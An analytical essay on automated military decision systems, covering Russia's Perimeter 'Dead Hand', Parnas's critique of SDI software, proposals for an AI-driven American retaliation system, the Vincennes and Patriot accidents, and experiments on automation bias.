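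It is unclear how much the officers would decide. In Field's account, they launch the rockets once the conditions are met, which sounds like a standing order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as delegating launch authority to a lower-level official, which suggests that he could refuse. Either way, there is a human in the loop, but he is in a bunker that has just lost contact with the people most likely to know what happened.

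### Whether Perimeter could fire by itself

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, maintains that Perimeter is only a backup means of communication. In a comment under his blog post *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), he wrote that it "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In the post, he analysed an internal Communist Party document from 1985. He concluded that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system, which senior officials could have activated in advance during a crisis, but had never built it.

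Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces describes another rejected design, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Once someone had activated this version, the command rockets would have launched unless the system received an order to stop within a set time. A broken radio might therefore have started a nuclear war. The planners dropped the idea because they might have been unable to stop the process, which was also Kahn's objection to his machine. In the version they deployed, Podvig writes, the rockets launch only on a human order from a central or reserve command post.

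The clearest official statement, which fits this description, came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said its rockets could deliver an order to launchers that could not receive it any other way, according to *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

More recent Russian statements are harder to interpret. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded the country's potential adversaries of Perimeter as a threat, without saying how it works. Military officers have been more specific in writing about Object 1335, a command complex inside a mountain in the Urals. The Insider reports that V. G. Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 that Perimeter's automation system was about to begin experimental duty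 there. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin credited it with the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

Journalists from The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center found these publications and combined them with procurement records. They calculated that contractors had bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the complex, and in September 2026 they reported a revival of the Dead Hand. In his reply, *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig accepted that Russia had built the facility but objected to the word "revival", saying that the system "never went away".

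Russia's official newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, also reported the findings. Its reporter, Esina (2026), called Perimeter a system of automatic retaliation and quoted a Norwegian military lecturer who linked the work to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. The threat of such bombs would explain the steel and concrete, but it would not show what the computers inside are allowed to do.

Khalin's phrase may mean that a machine can decide to retaliate, or that once a person gives the order, the command rockets relay it to the missiles without further action by the missile crews. The command rockets and their backup role are well documented, and the best evidence suggests that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic mode but rejected it. However, Khalin is a retired general whose phrase could mean that such a mode exists, and outsiders cannot inspect the software to check.

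### The argument that Perimeter allowed leaders to wait

According to The Citizen, Yarynich thought the system also protected against hasty decisions by the leadership. If a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed had reached the Kremlin after 1985, leaders without Perimeter would have had a few minutes to choose between firing on an unconfirmed report and perhaps dying before they could reply. With Perimeter, they could have switched the system on, waited half an hour, and switched it off when no bombs fell.

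This is a serious argument because it addresses the main attraction of launch on warning. But Perimeter protects the order to fire, not the missiles, so leaders who expected to lose most of their silos in the first strike would still have been tempted to launch early. The argument also depends on how leaders would behave, and there is no known case in which a leader waited because of Perimeter.

A retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, as Dr. Strangelove points out in the film when he learns that the Soviets have kept their machine secret. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret too. This makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, which it could do without anyone in Washington knowing about it, than if it was meant to frighten American ones.

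### Parnas and the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative

Automatic retaliation does the most harm if it launches when there is no attack, whereas missile defence has to work the first time an attack comes. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Its computers would have had to detect launches, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes, with little time for people to intervene. Automation was easier to justify in SDI than in Perimeter, because an interceptor fired by mistake does far less damage than a nuclear missile.

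David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on the software of the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, sat on a panel that advised the programme on computing. He did not object to weapons work in general, but in 1985 he resigned and submitted a set of essays, published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, which argued that nobody would ever be able to trust the programme's software.

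Parnas began with the difference between software and other engineered products. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty, an engineer can be confident that it will hold fifteen. A program that passes a test at ten and at twenty may still fail at fifteen, because it has an enormous number of separate states and one wrong instruction may affect only a few of them. Programmers therefore make software reliable by testing it, using it and correcting what goes wrong, and Parnas thought SDI ruled out all three.

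Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, because that would require a full-scale nuclear attack. A simulation includes only what its designers have thought of, and the designers of the Greenland radar had not anticipated echoes from the moon. The Soviet Union would also try to defeat the software by using decoys and flight paths that the programmers had never seen. It would attack the sensors and communication links too, so nobody could know in advance which parts of the network would still be working.

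The last difficulty was that a nuclear war, which might last 30 to 90 minutes, would leave no time to find a fault, correct it and try again. In Parnas's experience, military software became dependable only after repairs in the field, and the Navy sometimes flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make them. He did not expect artificial intelligence to help, because programs built from experts' rules of thumb were even harder to predict in unfamiliar cases.

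In a teaching case about the dispute, Bowyer (2002) summarises Parnas's claim as one of impossibility in principle. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked this claim in *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in his archive, arguing that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Supporters also pointed to the space programme, where they believed software had caused far fewer failures than hardware, though nobody in the debate seems to have counted the failures.

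The panel Parnas had left proposed a more practical answer, which was to divide the defence into loosely connected battle stations that could each fight alone. Engineers could then test each station separately, and a fault in one would not disable the others. Other supporters of the system replied that it did not have to be perfect. If it stopped even half the warheads, Soviet planners could no longer be sure which American missiles would survive a first strike, and that uncertainty might be enough to deter them.

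McCarthy was right that complexity alone does not make verification impossible. But verification proves only that a program meets its specification, and this specification would have had to describe Soviet decoys that did not exist yet. The space programme is a poor comparison because no enemy was trying to confuse its spacecraft. The proposal for separate stations is better because it limits how far a fault can spread, although every station might still run the same program and misidentify the same decoy.

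Parnas's argument is therefore strongest against the shield Reagan described, which was supposed to make nuclear missiles obsolete. A country would need great confidence in such a shield before it gave up its own missiles. The argument is weaker against a partial defence, because the United States would still have its missiles if the software failed. The United States never built the full system, so no attack or realistic trial settled the dispute.

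### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) renewed the case for automatic retaliation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published that August, arguing that new weapons were taking away the president's time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about 30 for an intercontinental missile. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until it was too late.

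"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019) suggested that the president choose responses ahead of time. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the matching approved response and direct the forces. In all accounts of Perimeter, that system waits for nuclear explosions. The proposed American system would act on its own assessment of missiles still in flight, so a false warning could be enough to start a war.

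Lowther and McGiffin also discussed forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence warning, and placing American weapons near an adversary's borders to push it into arms control. They acknowledged that AI had failed many times, and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever remedy the country chose. Field still thinks they clearly favoured the AI system.

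O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise that new weapons had greatly shortened the president's time to respond. Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports, but it cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. If O'Brien is right, the president's time is still short, but the case for a new kind of command system loses most of its urgency.

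Both sides agreed that American forces must be able to retaliate. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, argued that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate faster attacks because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means the country has already suffered a first one. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not shoot down incoming missiles either. It could save lives only by deterring the attack, and submarines hidden at sea already provide much of that deterrence. However, there may be no one left alive to give the submarines orders. O'Brien suggested cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

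Horowitz pointed out that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever fought a nuclear exchange. Wiener had raised the same difficulty in 1960. Lowther and McGiffin conceded part of this, noting that a program can master Go by playing over and over, while nuclear war allows no such practice. O'Brien added that a Go program always sees the whole board correctly, whereas an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once fighting began.

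O'Brien accepted AI in intelligence work, as long as computers only advised and people made the decisions. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. If software had matched the photographs sooner, American leaders would have known that there might be nuclear warheads in Cuba when they were planning to bomb and invade it.

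Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin answered some of their critics in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. By then, a US policy review in 2022 had committed the country to keeping a human in the loop, as a former White House official recounts in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The system Lowther and McGiffin now proposed had a manual and an automatic mode. After taking office, the president would work through many attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show him the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, which he might switch on in a crisis after telling the adversary, it would authorise that response by itself.

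They also proposed that several algorithms of different design assess each piece of data, and that a person step in whenever the algorithms disagreed. Agreement would be little evidence that the algorithms were right if developers had trained them all on the same simulated attacks, because they might share a blind spot. Referring disagreements to a person is sensible, but it uses up the minutes the system is supposed to save.

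Lowther and McGiffin reasonably object that a president who has never practised may now have less than ten minutes to choose a response. Exercises and choices made in peacetime could improve that decision without an automatic mode. If an attack resembled none of the scenarios, the automatic mode would still carry out the president's choice for the closest match. He might have made that choice two years earlier, without knowing about a ceasefire signed the week before the attack or an accident at a Russian missile base. In manual mode he could take such facts into account, although automation bias might lead him to accept the system's recommendation anyway.

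Some evidence suggests that an automatic threat would influence an adversary. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a person controlled the weapons, and others that a computer would launch them automatically. The automatic version made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would carry out the threat. It made members of parliament nine percentage points more willing to back down, even though on average they did not find it more believable.

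The respondents were answering questions about an imaginary crisis, and many did not change their minds. They also knew from the survey that the automatic system existed, whereas a real government would have to take an adversary's word for it, since no state is likely to publish its launch software as proof. A state might therefore be tempted to bluff, claiming to have handed the decision to a machine while keeping it in human hands.

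## Air-defence accidents: Vincennes, Dhahran and Patriot, 1988 to 2003

The United States never built the shield that Parnas criticised, but it used smaller computerised air-defence systems in war. An accident with the Navy's Aegis system killed 290 people on an airliner in 1988, and accidents with the Army's Patriot killed 28 soldiers in a barracks in 1991 and three airmen in 2003. The Aegis ship's computer had correct data on the airliner, but the crew believed something else. In the barracks accident, the Patriot's computer was wrong and its crew had no way to tell.

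The Air Force had automated air defence with SAGE because time was short, and by the 1980s defenders had far less of it. Iran could launch its Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a few minutes' notice, and they took only seconds to arrive, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired in 1991, covered about a mile a second at the speed given in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The sky was also crowded, with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week over the Persian Gulf in 1988. A computer could track all the aircraft but, like SAGE, could not always identify them.

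### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Crews can choose how much of the work to delegate to Aegis and Patriot. In manual operation, the computer tracks the aircraft, and people choose the target, the weapon and the moment to fire. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer also ranks the threats and prepares an engagement, but a person must approve the launch (a human in the loop). In an automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it (a human on the loop). Automatic operation suits attacks with too many missiles for people to handle one at a time.

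Aegis crews also enter rules, called doctrine, that the computer applies by itself. One rule in force on the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988 labelled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Airbus airliners do not fly that high or that fast. To fire a long-range missile that day, an officer had to assign the target and select the weapon, the captain had to turn a key, and another operator had to authorise the launch. The ship's one working close-range gun was in an automatic mode, but with a "hold fire" setting on.

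### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran's air force also used, and headed towards the ship. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had magnetic tapes on which Aegis had recorded the aircraft's track second by second. Witnesses on another American ship, USS Sides, confirmed the main points.

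The radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. One operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because local orders required that label for everything that took off from Iran.

The crew then used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or ground station sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. The airliner replied in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But an operator also saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport at Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The zone from which his set accepted replies did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he did not move it by hand,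 so the zone stayed over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground there.

He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another man attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens. The display showed an F-14 from then on only because the crew had entered the label. An officer had a sailor check the airline schedule for the flight, and the sailor reported that there was none. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the sailor's failure to find the flight partly to the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

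When the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, the crew's picture of the aircraft differed from the recorded data on nearly every point.

| | Recorded data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,400 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
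| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual airline route and veering towards another US ship |
| Type | None, since Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

At least one man's memory of 7,800 feet came from the wreck, which fell past that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. But a petty officer had begun to report a descent 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, while the airliner was still climbing. The Department of Defense investigators suggested that he may have called out only the range, which was shrinking, and that others mistook it for the altitude. He may also have mixed up the range and altitude on his readout.

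A change of track number may also have confused the crew. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from Sides. Shortly afterwards a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. The investigators ruled out a crossover, because the airliner's new number never belonged to two aircraft at once. However, a crew member who still had the old number in mind could have called up the wrong aircraft. One console displayed the friendly aircraft for five seconds, with a speed of 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner.

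Rogers did not usually read altitudes himself. The large screens in front of him could not show them in real time, and he was watching the gunboats. He relied on his senior air-defence officer, who had the correct altitude on his console but accepted what he heard on the circuit. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer testified. Navy medical specialists thought that once the men expected an F-14, they unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The men trusted one another's reports over the machine's data, so this was not quite automation bias. Another officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

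American commanders disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report decided the outcome, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still attack and, without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and said that nobody had.

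Crowe's argument shows how much depended on the label the operator applied in the first minute. The captain of Sides had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he judged it no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle.

When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed. The official investigation cleared them of culpable conduct, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. He also wanted a better display, with the vital data in one place and an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The tapes preserved the data the computer held but not what Rogers and his senior officers had called up on their own displays, so they cannot establish what each man saw.

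### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery defending the nearby air base was switched on but never fired.

Patriot's radar first searches the whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next and processes only the echoes from that area, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer classifies it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the echoes from a real missile.

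The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals:

1/10 = 0.000110011001100110011... in binary, without end

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest and used about 0.099999905 instead of 0.1. That loses roughly 0.000000095 seconds at each tick of the clock. The battery had been running for over 100 hours:

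100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A timing error of a third of a second matters little when the target is an aeroplane at Mach 2, especially if the crew restarts the computer every few hours. GAO calculated that against a Scud the error moved the gate by 687 metres, which assumes a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large, because the system lost its target once the gate had moved by about 137 metres, half its own size, which took about 20 hours of running.

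Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, in batteries that moved often and ran for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, the Army put the batteries in fixed positions and left them running. The system was brittle in a simple sense, because it depended on conditions that no longer held, and the crew's screen showed no warning of this.

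People outside the battery had known about the error for two weeks. The Israelis recorded their Patriots' data, and on 11 February they reported that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. The Army's Patriot office thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that nobody else ran the system for so long. It never calculated that a shift of 20 percent in eight hours would become 50 percent in 20. The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later it warned users against "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told the crew to do it.

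### Patriots against friendly aircraft, 2003

Twelve years later Patriot batteries were again used in a war against Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, one of them shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April Patriots destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

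The inquiry into the Tornado's loss is the most detailed public account of how this happened. The battery's main task was to protect troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identified such missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, though the threat from Iraq was much narrower, and the Tornado met them as it came down to land.

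A working IFF set would have prevented the attack. The Tornado's set had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew got no cockpit warning. The battery queried the aircraft using the encrypted Mode 4 and got no answer. It could not fall back on Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because it had not loaded the codes. The operators probably took the lack of a reply as confirmation that the track was hostile, but it was not new evidence, because the computer had already used it to classify the Tornado as a missile.

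Officers elsewhere had a fuller picture of the sky, but the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising missiles in general, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before. That success is unlikely to have made them more sceptical of the system.

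The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found similar problems across the Patriot force, whose operating procedure was "largely automatic". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado still made the final decision, but based it on one symbol on a screen, the lack of an IFF reply and a rule that permitted fire. In the F/A-18 shooting, the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, a witness who was in a command post recalls a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's maker, running in and shouting "Don't shoot!" as the operators stared at their screens.

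Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, nearly as many as the real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time, the same problem that officers faced with nuclear warnings.

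### Ding on procurement

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that military software accidents stem partly from how armed forces buy and develop the software. Scholars usually explain such accidents with Perrow's theory of normal accidents or with research on "high-reliability" organisations, which handle dangerous technology safely. Ding thinks both are useful but neglect procurement. Armed forces often outsource software to contractors and give its future users little say in the design. Ding also considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China, and notes that navies depend on navigation software.

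His argument fits Dhahran well. The limit on running time arose because the system was designed for a different war, and the office that maintained the software guessed wrong about how soldiers were using it. The argument also fits the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft met missile criteria that had been written without Iraq in mind. In the Vincennes case, it would apply to the screens that did not show altitude, but not to the gun battle or the order to treat every Iranian take-off as hostile.

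But giving users more say would not have been enough. At Dhahran the developers received data from users and corrected the code within five days. The Army then took ten days to deliver it, because it had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. By 2003, training exercises had also exposed the weakness of Mode 4 many times, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

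### The case for keeping the systems on

In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and no ballistic missile caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. A single Scud had killed 28 people in 1991, so Patriot may well have saved more coalition troops in 2003 than the three it killed.

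Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), she points out that Iraq's ballistic missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriots failed against low-flying cruise missiles. The board acknowledged that the ballistic missiles were fairly slow, but thought their short range made them harder targets.

Patriot's record from 1991 is much weaker. The Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced this to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel (Slate, *How good are those Patriot missiles?*, 2003). GAO later put the figure at 9 percent and the Israeli military at 2 percent. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the dispute at length. Even with an accurate clock, the battery at Dhahran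 would perhaps have had only a poor chance of stopping the Scud that hit the barracks.

Holding fire can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 of its crew. American commanders then reminded captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the memory of Stark among the reasons why Rogers fired. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf on the grounds that no other American ship could deal as well with a Silkworm missile.

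These arguments justify having the systems, but not every setting. All nine of Patriot's successes in 2003 were against ballistic missiles, and a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado under separate rules for anti-radiation missiles. The Army could therefore have narrowed those rules without losing any of the nine successes. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the soldiers who fired on it mistook it for a ballistic missile, and stricter criteria for ballistic missiles might have let a real one through.

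The board asked for safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence units and more control for Patriot's operators. It also accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the largely automatic procedure it was criticising. More control will not prevent accidents by itself, since the crew of Vincennes controlled every step of the launch. The board wanted new displays and training to accompany the added control. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide would need a screen that showed why the computer had classified a track as a missile, and practice in spotting its mistakes.

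## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes, 1999 to 2026

In 1999, three psychologists published an experiment on how well people monitor a machine that is usually right. Such research distinguishes two errors. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 made this error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. An officer would make this error if his software failed to mark a building as a hospital and he therefore never checked what it was.

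Both errors are forms of automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output when it is right, is called algorithm aversion. The crew of the Vincennes came close to this when they believed one another's reports instead of the altitude that Aegis had recorded.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned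 them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map never were, so a student could catch any mistake by looking at another part of the same screen.

Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

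Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the other 12. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how serious a mistake would be. It would be good for routine radio calls, but bad if one of the 12 events were an airliner that the aid had labelled a fighter.

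On average, the students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. These results suggest that asking operators whether they trust a system is a poor way to predict whether they will check it.

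Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students during training that they must verify each one. Only explaining the two kinds of error beforehand, and how to avoid them, helped. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, while an unreported event does not.

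*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots of computerised airliners made the same kinds of error as students in similar situations, although professionals might be expected to care more. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The experiment cannot show whether feeling accountable made these pilots careful or whether they felt accountable because they were careful. Some pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that they had expected but that had never appeared, so an inquiry that relies on an operator's memory may conclude that he checked when he did not.

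### Why a more reliable machine gets less scrutiny

A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote this finding in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) and call it a paradox, but it has a simple explanation. Checking takes effort, and someone who checks a machine that is wrong one time in ten soon finds a mistake and has a reason to keep checking. If the machine is wrong one time in 1,000, the same person may check for weeks without finding a mistake.

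Harm can fall even when operators scrutinize a machine less, if the machine makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a machine is wrong once in ten times and its operators catch eight out of ten mistakes. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 20 get through. If a better machine is wrong once in 1,000 times and its operators catch nothing, only one mistake gets through. Replacing the old machine would be sensible even though the new one would have no effective supervision.

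But the commander in this example now has only one safeguard, a good machine, because the person who is supposed to check its output approves whatever it produces. If conditions change and the machine starts to be wrong one time in ten, all 100 mistakes will get through until somebody notices. Brittleness and automation bias therefore make each other worse, since months of good results give operators good reason to stop checking just before conditions change.

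### The aircraft survey in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a military task and a much larger sample than earlier experiments. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their own answers.

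Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who knew a little to be overconfident. The results roughly matched this expectation. Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching answers after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 percent as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

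The people who relied on AI most were close to the average respondent, so "a little knowledge" describes much of the public. The figure for the most knowledgeable is less certain, because only 25 people in the whole survey answered both questions about AI correctly.

A larger problem is that the 25 percent who switched includes people who corrected a wrong answer as well as people whom the AI misled. Better evidence comes from respondents who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rather than the reverse rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people decide when to take its advice, but the survey did not assign anyone to learn about it, and the better informed may have differed in other ways.

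### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide.

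| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. Its figures are higher because it covers only the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. The percentages above it are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the other trials roughly doubles the rate. Twenty errors in about 258 trials, for example, is 7.8 percent. The higher figures are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often people will follow the machine when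 it is wrong. A cadet would do so about one time in 12, and a member of the public nearly one time in five.

The figures for rejecting right advice, 44 and 45 percent, are harder to interpret. The number of trials is almost exactly what it would be if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the respondent's first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept his answer would then count as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The figures therefore do not show that nearly half of these people were averse to algorithms.

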